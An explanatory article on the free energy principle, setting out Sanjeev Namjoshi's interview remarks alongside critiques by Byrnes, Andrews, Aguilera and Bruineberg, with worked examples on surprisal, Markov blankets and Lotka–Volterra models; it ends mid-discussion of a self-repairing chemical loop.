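# Sanjeev Namjoshi's answers to critics of the free energy principle

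## Who Namjoshi is and what the free energy principle says

The free energy principle is the mathematical claim that any system that persists and stays distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising a statistical quantity called variational free energy. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, developed the idea in the 2000s as a theory of the brain. He and his collaborators later extended it to living things in general and to some nonliving systems. Active inference applies the principle to agents that perceive and act, whether animals or machines.

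Sanjeev Namjoshi is a machine learning engineer who explains the free energy principle to other engineers. MIT Press published his 644-page textbook, *Fundamentals of Active Inference*, in March 2026. The principle's many critics often raise four objections: that no observation could refute it, that it rests on confusing a model with the thing modelled, that it does not determine any particular algorithm, and that agents built on it do not scale to hard problems. Namjoshi has replied mostly in interview remarks, often while explaining something else.

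### Career and publications

Namjoshi came to the subject from laboratory biology. He studied yeast genetics for three years, then switched to neuroscience and earned a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin for work on proteins and RNA in neurons. According to his website, he then held two postdoctoral posts. In the first, he applied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, to human decision-making. In the second, he used computer vision to detect brain cancer in MRI scans.

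During the first of these posts, in 2018, he was trying to write a grant application when he found Friston's 2013 paper "Life as We Know It". He told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that the paper inspired him, but "I didn't understand any of it". He spent about three years reading neuroscience, physics, statistics and philosophy. He found no good way for a newcomer to get into the field, and his notes became the textbook. According to the company announcement *KUNGFU.AI welcomes Sanjeev Namjoshi*, he was already writing it when he joined the AI company as a senior engineer, after data science jobs at three other firms. He took a sabbatical from January to July 2023 to work on the book full time.

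In December 2023 he joined VERSES, a company whose research laboratory publishes on active inference. He appears to have since moved to Noumenal Labs, although the publisher's note on the book still lists him at VERSES. Noumenal Labs works on robotics, and its company profile, Austin Startups' *Noumenal Labs*, names active inference as its approach. Its founding document, *Noumenal Labs White Paper* (Ramstead, Pattisapu and colleagues, 2025), sets out design principles for machines that extend human understanding without replacing people. Namjoshi did not co-write it, so its arguments should not count as his. Both employers have a commercial interest in active inference succeeding, which is relevant to his prediction that it will.

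The textbook covers the statistics behind active inference, its continuous-state and discrete-state versions, and later extensions. The publisher advertises it as free of proofs, lemmas and theorems, though Namjoshi says chapter 4 proves the central inequality. The publisher's description does not mention any discussion of the principle's critics. The book's early reception came largely from within the field. Friston calls it "an encyclopedic resource" in an endorsement printed by Penguin Random House. The Active Inference Institute had hosted Namjoshi's draft chapters since 2023 and was running a weekly reading group on the book by the time of its *June 2026 Newsletter*.

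Namjoshi is preparing a second book, on the physics of the principle. Until it appears, his views on the foundations have to be drawn mainly from two interviews. Ron Green, a former colleague at KUNGFU.AI who had read early copies of the textbook, interviewed him in February 2024 for the Hidden Layers podcast episode *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*. The longer interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi* (2024), was released on 22 October of that year and runs for two and three-quarter hours. Its transcript is machine-made, so its meaning is more reliable than its exact wording. Both hosts were friendly to the subject, and neither asked him to respond to a published critique of the principle.

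### Inferring rain from wetness

Namjoshi introduces the mathematics with an agent that can sense only whether things are wet and has to work out from that whether it is raining. He calls the environment, which actually produces wetness from rain, the generative process. The agent has a generative model, a joint probability distribution over hidden states (rain or no rain) and observations (wet or dry).

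The model has two parts. One is the prior, the probability of rain before the agent senses anything. The other is the likelihood, the probability of each observation given each state. Namjoshi gives no figures, but suppose that the prior probability of rain is 0.3, that the probability of wetness is 0.9 when it rains, and that it is 0.2 when it does not, since sprinklers and dew also wet things. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives the joint probabilities:

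- rain and wet: 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27
- no rain and wet: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The agent now senses wetness. Its model gives that observation a total probability of 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, so here it is −ln 0.41 = 0.892 nats (the nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Namjoshi usually says "surprise", and warns against reading too much psychology into the word. Surprisal is zero when the model gave the observation a probability of 1, and it rises without limit as the probability falls. Statisticians call the 0.41 the model evidence and use it to compare models, so low surprisal means high evidence.

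Bayes' theorem gives the belief the agent should hold after sensing wetness. Rain accounts for 0.27 of the 0.41 total probability of wetness, so the posterior probability of rain is 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659. In this framework, perception is the updating of the agent's belief in rain from 0.3 to 0.659.

### Variational free energy

The sum is easy to compute with two possible states, but with 30 yes-or-no hidden variables it has more than a billion terms. With continuous variables, it becomes an integral that usually has no convenient solution. The surprisal and the exact posterior both depend on this sum, so the agent can't compute either of them in realistic problems.

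The way round this, which Namjoshi stresses is standard machine learning, is to turn the problem into one of optimisation. The agent starts with an approximate belief, q, and scores it with a quantity that it can compute. That quantity is the variational free energy:

F = Σ q(s) ln [ q(s) / p(o, s) ]

Here s runs over the hidden states and o is the observation. Computing F requires only the agent's guess and the joint probabilities from its generative model. In the rain example, a guess of 0.5 for each state gives F = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.27) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.14) = 0.945 nats.

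F equals the surprisal plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the guess and the exact posterior, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so free energy can never fall below surprisal. Namjoshi derives this result from Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages of curved functions. For the guess of 0.5, free energy exceeds surprisal by 0.945 − 0.892 = 0.053 nats, all of it due to error in the guess.

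| Belief that it is raining | Free energy (nats) | Excess over surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (the prior, unrevised) | 1.158 | 0.267 |
| 0.500 | 0.945 | 0.053 |
| 0.600 | 0.899 | 0.007 |
| 0.659 (the exact posterior) | 0.892 | 0 |
| 0.900 | 1.050 | 0.158 |

An agent that keeps adjusting its belief to lower F will end at 0.659 without computing the posterior directly. In larger models the agent usually has to restrict its guess to a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and a gap may remain even at the best guess in that family.

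Namjoshi acknowledges that the name "free energy" causes confusion. Variational free energy comes from statistics and information theory, and he keeps it separate from the Helmholtz free energy of thermodynamics. The two are mathematically connected, but he leaves those connections for the second book. For active inference, he says, a reader can treat variational free energy purely as a loss function, the number that a learning system adjusts itself to reduce.

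### How action lowers surprisal

Once the belief about rain reaches 0.659, further inference cannot lower free energy, which has fallen to its lower bound, the surprisal of 0.892 nats. To lower it further, the agent needs a different observation. Under the same model, the probability of sensing dryness is 0.59, which corresponds to a surprisal of only 0.528 nats, so an agent that got under a roof and dried off would lower its free energy. Namjoshi describes this as closing the gap between the sensations the model predicts and those that arrive. This is different from the gap in the table, which only better inference can close.

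He gave the example of blood sugar on Hidden Layers. To the brain, the body is part of the outside world, and the brain's model predicts that blood sugar will stay within a certain range. When blood sugar falls, the incoming signals differ from the prediction. The brain could in principle remove the error by revising its model to expect low blood sugar, but an animal that did so would starve. Instead the animal eats, its blood sugar rises and the prediction comes true. The preferred range works like the set point of a thermostat, except that it is a probability distribution over sensations.

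Low surprisal is therefore good for an agent only if its model is good. Namjoshi gives the example of a creature whose model makes it surprising to be away from a fire. Walking into the flames would reduce its surprisal but destroy its body. He says evolution and learning supply creatures with models whose expectations suit them. The mathematics starts from such a model.

People also seek out surprises, such as magic tricks and loud music, which seems to count against the principle. Namjoshi responds that an agent may accept uncertainty now to learn something that reduces it later. Active inference handles such choices by scoring plans on another quantity, expected free energy, which depends partly on how much information a plan should provide.

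### From a single agent to anything that persists

So far this is a method for modelling agents, and an engineer could use it without believing anything about life or physics. The principle makes a broader claim. Namjoshi, explaining it on Machine Learning Street Talk, begins by observing that living things keep returning to a limited set of states. A human body stays within a few degrees of one temperature and breaks down outside that range. An organism has no direct access to the states of the world that keep it alive, only to the sensations they cause. But by keeping those sensations close to what its model predicts, it indirectly keeps itself within states it can survive. Surprisal measures how far the sensations depart from the prediction, and free energy is a substitute for surprisal when surprisal is too hard to compute. A system that keeps its free energy low over time will therefore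 tend to go on existing. The principle also makes the reverse inference, that a system that continues to exist is minimising free energy, and critics call this step a tautology.

That argument doesn't require a brain, and Namjoshi shows how little it does require with an example from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. Compound A turns into compound B, B into C, C into D, and D back into A, as long as they all stay close together. A wall holds them in place, and the wall itself depends on some of the compounds in the loop. If the wall starts to break down, raw materials drift in from outside and replenish it. The system persists through ordinary chemical feedback. Namjoshi says that once the boundary exists, one can describe what the system does to maintain it in the language of free energy. The principle doesn't explain how the boundary formed, which is a question for chemistry.

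The wall in this example is physical, but the principle requires only a statistical boundary, which its proponents call a Markov blanket. Once the states of the blanket are known, the inside of the system is statistically independent of the outside. Namjoshi divides the variables into four groups: external states, internal states, sensory states through which the outside affects the inside, and active states through which the inside affects the outside. The sensory and active states make up the blanket. If it dissolves, the two sides mix until they are statistically indistinguishable, and there is no longer a separate system to describe. Namjoshi left Markov blankets out of the textbook to keep it simple and plans to cover them in its successor.

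### How Namjoshi divides the field

Writers use "free energy principle", "active inference" and "Bayesian mechanics" in overlapping ways. Namjoshi admits that the lines are blurred, and offers a division that he thinks makes most sense for teaching. He treats the free energy principle as "an underlying principle applied in two different domains". The first, active inference, covers its application to brains, behaviour and artificial agents. The second, Bayesian mechanics, covers its application to physical systems in general, including the question of which systems it fits. The abstract of *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes this second field as a set of tools for modelling systems whose internal states encode beliefs about quantities outside them, so that the systems look as if they were doing statistical inference.

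He does not follow this scheme strictly. In the same interview he also calls active inference a very special case of Bayesian mechanics, which would make one field part of the other. Some of this looseness comes from the history of the terms. By his account, papers from around 2006 presented the principle and active inference together, the two terms began to separate from about 2010, and "Bayesian mechanics" appeared only around 2018.

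In early 2024, Namjoshi told Hidden Layers that the core ideas of active inference were probably fairly settled and that the remaining work was to extend and scale them, but that Bayesian mechanics was very theoretical and still under development. He described Bayesian mechanics to Machine Learning Street Talk as a proposal for a future branch of physics that most physicists would not yet have heard of. He also said that the underlying view of the brain is one of many that neuroscientists hold.

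## Can the free energy principle be wrong?

Critics often call the free energy principle a tautology, meaning that it is true by definition and no observation could count against it. Friston and several other proponents accept this description, and Namjoshi partly accepts it. They disagree with the critics about whether being a tautology is a fault.

### The tautology charge

The charge concerns the probabilities that go into surprisal. In the rain example, they came from the agent's model. For persisting systems in general, they come from the system's own behaviour, and the argument runs as follows:

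1. A long record of a persisting system gives each of its states a probability, equal to the share of time the system spends there.
2. The states it visits most therefore have the lowest surprisal.
3. Averaged over the record, surprisal is as low as it can be. Any other set of probabilities would give the same record a higher average.
4. If the system starts to behave differently, the probabilities change to match. If it falls apart, there is no longer a system to describe.

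Step 3 is a theorem (Gibbs' inequality) and holds whatever the system does. Step 4 disposes of anything that looked like a counterexample.

Low average surprisal doesn't distinguish a system that regulates itself from one that nothing disturbs. Suppose that a mammal's temperature, read to the nearest degree, is 37°C four times in five and is otherwise equally likely to be 36°C or 38°C. A reading of 37°C has a surprisal of 0.22 nats and each of the others has 2.30, so the average is 0.64. The mammal shivers and sweats to keep the average that low. A stone in a field drifts to the temperature of the air, and if that is equally likely to be any of 30 whole-degree values over a year, the stone's average surprisal is 3.40 nats. But a stone in a cellar where the air stays at 12°C has an average surprisal of zero, which is lower than the mammal's, and it does no work to stay at that temperature.

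Odd behaviour by the mammal would not refute the principle either. If it hibernates and its body cools to 5°C for months, 5°C becomes one of its usual states. A biologist can avoid this circular reasoning by fixing the expected range before taking any readings, which could then show that the biologist was wrong. But that would count against one model of one species, not against the principle.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by background, calls the principle "an unfalsifiable tautology" in *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He doesn't think that settles the matter, because he says the same of every proved theorem, so he asks whether the principle is useful. He objects to it as a theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. He doesn't object to the hypothesis that the cortex predicts its inputs by something like Bayesian inference, because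 that might be true or false.

Byrnes's standard of usefulness is Noether's theorem, which states that every symmetry in the laws of physics has a matching conservation law. A physicist who tries to show without it that a molecule alone in space keeps its angular momentum ends up more or less proving the theorem again. Mathematical trivia, by contrast, never comes up unless someone mentions it. Byrnes considers the free energy principle trivia because every claim he has seen so far about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without it.

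He also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies a particular behaviour by imagining the simplest thing that keeps itself intact without behaving that way. For example, an organism in a perfectly uniform environment could persist without learning anything about it, so the principle can't imply that organisms learn.

Byrnes's main example is a thermostat, which active inference describes as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. He asks what happens if the thermostat's spring sticks, if two thermostats must both close before the heater starts, or if the heater can start only once an hour. He bets that people who think of a feedback loop will answer easily and that people who think of predictions will struggle. Nobody has tested this, and his evidence is his own experience of designing control systems. But his questions are about how the parts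 of the heater interact, and the principle adds nothing to an ordinary description of those parts. He also objects that using the word "prediction" for both a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer hides what is special about the cortex.

*The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, treats the tautology as reason enough to reject the principle. Its abstract says that the principle's central claims amount to the slogan that systems act to preserve themselves, and that proponents count every outcome as support. It adds that the principle has not produced "a single novel, testable, and non-retrofit prediction" about brain or behaviour and should be retired.

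A single counterexample would refute that last claim, and *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) offers a candidate. In the DishBrain experiment of 2022, researchers connected living neurons in a dish to a simulated game of Pong, using ideas from active inference to design the feedback. They reported apparent learning within five minutes, which they did not see in control conditions. This is evidence that active inference can guide an experiment, but it does not test the principle, because a failure to learn would not have refuted it. The reply also concedes that an explanation without the principle should be possible.

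### Namjoshi's concession and his reductio

When Machine Learning Street Talk asked Namjoshi what the principle is, he said that agents found in their preferred states must be minimising free energy. He himself called this "a bit of a tautology", because agents that did not minimise it would not exist to be found there. He attributed this to the principle being a description of the system. He then framed the question as what an agent would need to do to keep itself in those states.

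He was less guarded on Hidden Layers, in *How Active Inference is Bridging Neuroscience and AI with Dr. Sanjeev Namjoshi*, where he argued by reductio ad absurdum that living things must be minimising free energy, "because if they weren't, they would be dead". He called this a heuristic argument and said that Bayesian mechanics is an attempt to formalise it in statistical physics.

According to an interviewer's preparatory notes, the textbook calls the principle a priori on pages xxiv, 89 and 124. Reasoning can establish an a priori truth without observation, so the label would fit his concession. The notes also list a question on whether active inference is falsifiable, so he may have answered it in that conversation. He did not address it in either 2024 interview.

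The reductio looks stronger than the tautology because it seems to give a reason, namely that a living thing whose sensations differed too much from its model's predictions would leave the states it can survive, and die.

The argument's force depends on what "model" means. If the model is only a summary of the states the animal usually occupies, then leaving those states just means ceasing to live as before, and the reductio repeats the tautology. If the model is something inside the animal that a biologist could discover independently, the argument is an empirical claim, and it has exceptions. In Namjoshi's own example, a creature that expects to be near a fire lowers its surprisal and dies. An animal with a poor model might also live for years in a place with plenty of food and no predators.

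A further problem is that persistence shows at most that surprisal is low, not that free energy is low. Free energy also includes the error in the agent's beliefs, so it can stay well above surprisal, as it did in the rain example for an agent that kept its prior. The reductio therefore needs a reason to think that the inside of the system carries roughly correct beliefs about the outside, and it doesn't include one.

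It also does not support Namjoshi's much bolder claim, in the same interview, that "the brain is calculating that quantity" and that neural activity changes to reduce it. An animal could stay alive without its brain calculating free energy. Experiments could count against this claim, and he said that researchers are testing the account in specific situations.

### The comparison with least action

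Friston defends the principle by comparing it with Hamilton's principle of stationary action, usually called least action. He made the comparison in The Brains Blog's *AI and Agency*, according to a critical comment there by a reader, Wolfgang Stegemann. In mechanics, the action of a path is the sum over time of a quantity called the Lagrangian, and the path that an object actually takes is one where small changes leave the action unchanged. For a ball of mass m at height x, the Lagrangian is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy:

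L = ½m(dx/dt)² − mgx

Applying the principle to this formula gives a downward acceleration of g. If the ball did something else, physicists would conclude that they had the wrong Lagrangian and would keep the principle. In Friston's analogy, the generative model corresponds to the Lagrangian, so an animal's unexpected behavior refutes a particular model of it.

Defenders therefore hold that only process theories can be tested. A process theory specifies how a brain or machine carries out the inference that the principle describes. Ramstead and colleagues make a similar distinction in a passage of *On Bayesian Mechanics* that *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* quotes. They regard a principle as mathematics for deriving equations of motion, which become testable once scientists tie their terms to something measurable. The philosopher Mel Andrews goes further and regards the demand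 for falsifiability as a category error.

Stegemann calls the division between principle and process theory a deflection. That seems too strong, since physicists divide their own work in the same way, but the division also makes the principle harder to support. If a process theory's failure does not count against the principle, its success counts in the principle's favour only if the theory follows from it. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* doubts that active inference follows from the principle. In its reading, the principle concerns beliefs about the present, while active inference adds goals, which are beliefs about the future. It treats active inference as merely inspired by the principle, so evidence such as DishBrain would support only active inference.

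Beren Millidge, who has worked on both active inference and the mathematics of the principle, argued in 2020 that unfalsifiable principles can still be better or worse. His example was a made-up "Principle of Prime Action", which states that the action is always a prime number. Someone could presumably find a Lagrangian that makes this true for any observed motion, so the principle is no easier to refute than least action. But those Lagrangians would probably be hideous, whereas those of real physics are short and simple. Millidge proposed scoring a principle by the length of the computer program needed to state the laws it yields, with shorter programs scoring higher. No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the score is more a way of thinking about simplicity than a usable measurement.

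He also compared what the two principles have achieved. The principle of least action unified classical mechanics, carried over into quantum theory and led to Noether's theorem. Millidge thought it was too early to say whether the free energy principle had produced substantial advances outside its own literature. His last test was whether the principle applies to a given system. Observation does matter for this test, because the principle's mathematics holds only for systems that meet certain conditions.

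### Conditions that real systems may not meet

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, listed these conditions and checked them in the simplest systems they could find. The mathematics starts from a system whose states change by a fixed rule plus random noise, divided into external, sensory, active and internal states. Its main requirements are:

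- **Sparse coupling.** External and internal states influence each other only through the sensory and active states.
- **A steady state.** The system settles into a stable long-run distribution over its states.
- **A Markov blanket.** The sensory and active states must also separate the inside from the outside statistically.
- **No circulating flow between groups.** Part of a system's motion takes it towards more probable states, and part takes it round among equally probable ones. This second part, the solenoidal flow, must not link one group of states to another.
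- **An informative average.** The average motion, over many occasions with the same blanket state, describes how the system actually moves.

No organism is strictly in a steady state, since organisms age and die. In 2020, Millidge was concerned about whether the results still hold when the conditions are only roughly met, just as calculations about planets still work when each planet is treated as a point.

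Aguilera and colleagues studied linear systems, in which influences add up, with weak connections between the parts. Earlier papers had suggested that sparse coupling produces a Markov blanket, but they found that in general it does not. Sensory and active states can influence both sides, and their past influence cannot be fully recovered from their present values, so the inside and outside remain related. The remaining dependence grows with the square of the connection strength, so it is small when the connections are weak. With one variable of each kind, unit noise and every connection set to 0.1, their formula gives −0.005, where exact independence requires zero.

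The requirement that there be no circulating flow is harder to satisfy. In these systems it holds only if actions have no direct effect on external states, sensations have no direct effect on internal states, and every remaining influence between groups is equally strong in both directions. Living things depend on unequal exchanges of matter and energy with their surroundings, so the authors did not expect them to meet these conditions.

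Their most serious objection is that the average flow may not describe how a system actually moves. They simulated a system with two external, two internal, one sensory and one active variable, and compared the movement of its most likely external state with the movement that the average flow implied. The two diverged, even when they made the noise very small. Proponents had by then begun to say that the system performs inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues replied with an analogy from evolution, that a population may maximise its fitness on average, but knowing this does little to help predict what one organism will do next.

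In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a reply to the critics, Heins and Da Costa (2022) agreed that sparse coupling does not generally guarantee a Markov blanket, and worked out when it does. If there is no circulating flow across the system's boundary, a blanket exists when certain products of two lists of numbers are zero. One list describes the circulating flow and the other describes the statistical dependence between states. Heins and Da Costa expect both lists to be mostly zeros in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours, so the nonzero entries should rarely coincide.

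If two lists each have three nonzero entries in random places, the chance that none coincide is 29 per cent for lists of 10 numbers and 99 per cent for lists of 1,000. But the entries in a real system need not fall at random. For example, a receptor that spans a membrane is linked to both sides, which could put nonzero entries in the same place in both lists. Heins and Da Costa acknowledged that their argument rests on assumptions about real systems and left checking them to future work. Their commentary does not answer the objection about averages.

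Proponents have since changed the definition of the boundary. Da Costa's doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), which Friston co-supervised, defines it by the paths that states take over time instead of by the states at one moment. The thesis reports a conjecture, so far only partially demonstrated, that in large, nonlinear systems a boundary defined by paths implies one defined by states. Under the new definition, the 2021 results do not automatically apply to the current theory, and someone has to show which real systems satisfy the new conditions.

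Machine Learning Street Talk asked Namjoshi how to find the best division between a system and its surroundings. He called this an active area of research and said that the most promising answer involved weak and strong Markov blankets. A weak blanket allows some coupling between the two sides, and the aim is to measure how much coupling there can be while the principle still holds. He asked which systems the principle applies to, and whether it would hold for a system "sort of half mixed" with its environment. He did not mention Aguilera and colleagues, but he accepted that the scope of the principle is unsettled.

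He did not say at what point a blanket would be too weak. In the same interview, he hoped that Bayesian mechanics would eventually model weather, earthquakes, epilepsy and stock markets. Researchers would have to check separately whether each of these meets the conditions, and any of them could fail to.

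## Mel Andrews and the difference between a model and the thing modelled

Checking whether a real system meets these conditions means comparing mathematics with the world. Mel Andrews thinks that both critics and supporters of the free energy principle have confused the two. *The math is not the territory* (Andrews, 2021) proposes that the principle is only mathematics, and that people who ask whether it is true therefore misunderstand what kind of thing it is.

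### Structure and construal

Andrews borrows the philosopher Michael Weisberg's distinction between a model's structure and its construal. The structure is the mathematics alone, and the construal is the modeller's statement of what the mathematics represents and how closely it should fit.

The example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka proposed in 1910 for chemical reactions and Vito Volterra applied to fish in 1926. Fishing in the Adriatic almost stopped during the First World War, and the biologist Umberto d'Ancona found that predatory fish had multiplied while their prey had declined. In their usual form, the equations are:

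dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − cy

In Volterra's construal, x is the number of prey and y the number of predators. Prey breed at rate a, predators die at rate c, and the xy terms describe predators eating prey. Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of c/e prey and a/b predators. If a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and e = 0.02, the averages are 25 prey and 10 predators. Fishing that removes both at a rate of 0.2 lowers a to 0.8 and raises c to 0.7, so the averages become 35 prey and 8 predators. Stopping the fishing therefore helps the predators, as d'Ancona found.

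If x and y are interpreted as chemical concentrations, the same arithmetic describes someone draining both chemicals from a vessel. Fish counts from the Adriatic could show that Volterra's model was wrong, but they could not be evidence against the equations.

Andrews applies this to the free energy principle, which researchers have used to model neurons, the growth of embryos and human societies. Some of their models are materialist and others dualist, and some assume that the brain contains representations while others assume that it doesn't. If "the free energy principle" means all of these models, it contradicts itself. Andrews would reserve the name for the shared mathematics, which is "an empty formalism", and call the interpreted versions "FEP models". Scientists can test each of these experimentally. Demanding a falsifiable prediction from the mathematics is a category error, like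 asking what evidence supports Conway's Game of Life, a set of rules for switching the squares of a grid on and off.

Critics make this error when they attack the principle by attacking something built on it. For example, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman set out to assess the principle but concentrated on process theories. Another critic, Andrew Sims, credited the principle with predictions about the cortex's wiring that belong to predictive coding, a separate theory of the brain. Andrews says people's real worry, which they tend to admit only over beers at conferences, is that the principle has no content. Andrews agrees but doesn't consider this a fault.

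Andrews also criticizes the principle's enthusiasts. Ramstead, Friston and a co-author wrote in 2018 that the principle "explains" how living systems resist decay. In Andrews's view, mathematics explains nothing without a construal. Anyone who models an organism with the principle has already assumed a Markov blanket and a steady state. The generative model follows from those assumptions, so deriving it reveals nothing about the organism.

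Andrews calls the underlying mistake reification, or treating a feature of a model as a feature of the world. It often happens when a structure moves to a new field and keeps part of its old interpretation. When the physicist Richard Feynman used free energy to approximate hard calculations, the quantity was the Helmholtz free energy of a physical system. Geoffrey Hinton and other machine learning researchers adopted the method in the 1990s, and from then on the quantity was purely statistical. Reading variational free energy as physical energy stored in the brain brings back Feynman's interpretation. Namjoshi avoids this mistake by distinguishing the two quantities.

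Andrews's proposal protects the principle from refutation, but it also means the principle can't be credited with explaining life. The proposal leaves out a claim that proponents care about, that the mathematics fits every system that persists. That claim is about the world and could be false, since real systems may not meet the conditions, so a critic who asks for evidence of it has not made a category error.

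### From statistical tool to physical boundary

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) accuse much of the literature of reifying Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as a tool for reasoning about networks of variables. A variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

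One of their examples is a burglar alarm that responds to movement. A burglar or a cat may cause the movement, and a power surge can also set off the alarm. The blanket of "movement" therefore contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once the owner knows about all four, a neighbour's phone call about the alarm adds no information about whether anything moved. The blanket shows which information is redundant, and its members do not form a physical boundary such as a membrane.

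Bruineberg and colleagues trace the change of meaning largely to "Life as We Know It", the 2013 paper that drew Namjoshi to the field. In it, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another at short range. He recorded which particles electrochemically influenced which others, chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and identified their blanket. The blanket particles surround the eight internal ones and look like a cell membrane.

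The critics don't find this surprising, because when forces are short-range, the particles that interact with a cluster will be the ones next to it. Friston also chose how many particles to call internal and left the simulation's Newtonian forces out of the network. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have given a different network. Yet later authors wrote as if the blanket were a part of the organism that separates it from its surroundings. Bruineberg and colleagues call this new construct a "Friston blanket", to distinguish it from Pearl's.

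They use the knee-jerk reflex to show what can go wrong. The spinal neurons that move the leg respond both to commands from the patient's brain and to the tap of a doctor's hammer. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its effect and the hammer is another cause of that effect. The hammer therefore belongs to the patient's blanket, which is absurd if the blanket is the patient's boundary. A modeller can remove the hammer from the blanket by adding the tendon and sensory nerve between hammer and spine, but then a decision about how detailed to make the model has moved the boundary. A more detailed model could always include a cause closer to the brain.

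Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a blanket to mark a real boundary must first justify choosing one network over another, and that the mathematics doesn't justify that choice. They don't conclude that organisms lack boundaries.

Bruineberg and colleagues cite Andrews as an ally, but in *Making Reification Concrete*, Andrews (2022) thought they had overstated the charge of reification. Nobody had properly defined the term, so Andrews offered a definition and concluded that the work they criticised fell short of full-blown reification. Bruineberg and colleagues replied by quoting Friston's commentary on their paper, in which he asked whether the principle uses Markov blankets "in an ontological sense", meaning as a claim about what exists, and answered "Yes".

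That answer shows that Friston makes a claim about the world, but not that he thinks the mathematics alone proves it. In another commentary, the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who has written several papers with him, pointed out that those papers state their extra philosophical premises openly. The charge of reification is stronger against authors who say they can read boundaries off the formalism. Ramstead, Friston and two co-authors came close to this in 2019, when they wrote that they were "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

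### The reply from Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston

In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022, revised June 2025), Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston argue that the accusation of a map-territory fallacy is itself a fallacy. They name Bruineberg and colleagues and the philosopher Thomas van Es as their targets, and cite Andrews in agreement. They accept that the free energy principle has no empirical content and that trying to falsify it would be like trying to falsify calculus.

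In their first argument, Ramstead and colleagues distinguish two models. The scientist has a generative model that covers both the system and its surroundings. Within that model, the system's internal states vary with the external states, so the scientist can read the internal states as estimates of the external ones. They describe the scientist's model as a map of the part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map. They say nobody has to suppose that a particle literally performs inference, because "what is at stake is an 'as if' description", though in a footnote they cite other work that defends the literal reading.

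The "as if" reading answers Andrews's objection because it makes inference a feature of the description, not of the system described. It is also weaker than Ramstead and Friston's position in 2019, when they called their claims about boundaries ontological. The 2022 paper admits that the language around the mathematics has sometimes been ambiguous.

The paper later redefines the "territory" as the generative model and the "map" as the beliefs that internal states encode. But a generative model is a probability distribution, so both map and territory are now mathematical. Andrews and Bruineberg were asking how the mathematics relates to an actual cell or brain, and these definitions do not answer that question.

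The second argument is that the free energy principle gives the best possible model of a physical system. The argument relies on the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probability distribution that agrees with what is known and assumes as little as possible beyond that. Ramstead and colleagues present a proof that minimising free energy is equivalent to applying this rule under certain constraints. They infer that the free energy principle limits what can count as a model of a physical process.

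A die shows what "best possible" means here. If a gambler knows only that the average roll is 3.5, maximum entropy assigns each face a probability of one in six. But a crooked die that lands only on 1 or 6, equally often, has the same average. If the gambler is rolling that die, the distribution is still the best one given the information, but it is badly wrong about the die. The authors concede that a model is only as good as the constraints built into it, and that the results depend mostly on the choice of generative model. Bruineberg and colleagues had asked how to justify that choice. The argument also assumes that systems model their surroundings, which is part of what the critics want proponents to establish.

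The Brains Blog post *Response to Karl Friston* suggests a position between treating the principle as empty mathematics and treating it as literal truth. It compares the principle with Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb another to the height it started from. The law is valid in an idealised world without friction. We can check Galileo's idealisation by polishing the slopes and watching the ball climb closer to its starting height, but the principle so far lacks such a check. Proponents would need to show that real systems fit the principle better as they come closer to meeting its conditions.

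### Namjoshi on models and agents

No direct reply from Namjoshi to Andrews has been found. The 2026 interviewer's question about falsifiability cites Andrews's 2021 paper, but no answer from Namjoshi could be found. The question also blurs Andrews's distinction between the mathematics of the principle and the models built with it. Andrews's argument exempts the mathematics from falsification, but a model of an animal built with active inference has a construal and can fail a test.

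Namjoshi's general view of models is close to Andrews's. When Machine Learning Street Talk asked him whether simple systems are really agents or only behave as if they were, he said that scientists always distinguish a model from its target system, and that several models can describe the same system. If reality behaves as a model predicts, he said, people can treat the two as the same for practical purposes, just as they get by with eyes that cannot detect infrared light. He said "I don't know" about what a thing is in itself. He would choose words such as "agent" based on how useful they are.

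Namjoshi first said that Deacon's loop of four compounds inside a self-renewing wall involved no agency as people normally understand it. A few minutes later he said that he would call the loop an agent if someone modelled it as a system controlling its environment, and that "it's a choice".

By his own standard of usefulness, the label should help someone predict what the loop will do. Let w be the fraction of the wall that is intact. Suppose that damage removes 0.05 of a full wall each hour and that raw materials drifting in through the gaps repair half of the missing part each hour:

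dw/dt = 0.5(1 − w) − 0.05

The wall settles at w = 0.9, where repair balances damage. If the damage doubles, it settles at 0.8. Active inference describes the loop as "expecting" a complete wall, sensing an error of 1 − w and acting to reduce it. With a suitable generative model, moving down the slope of free energy gives the same repair term, 0.5(1 − w), so the wall settles at the same two values.

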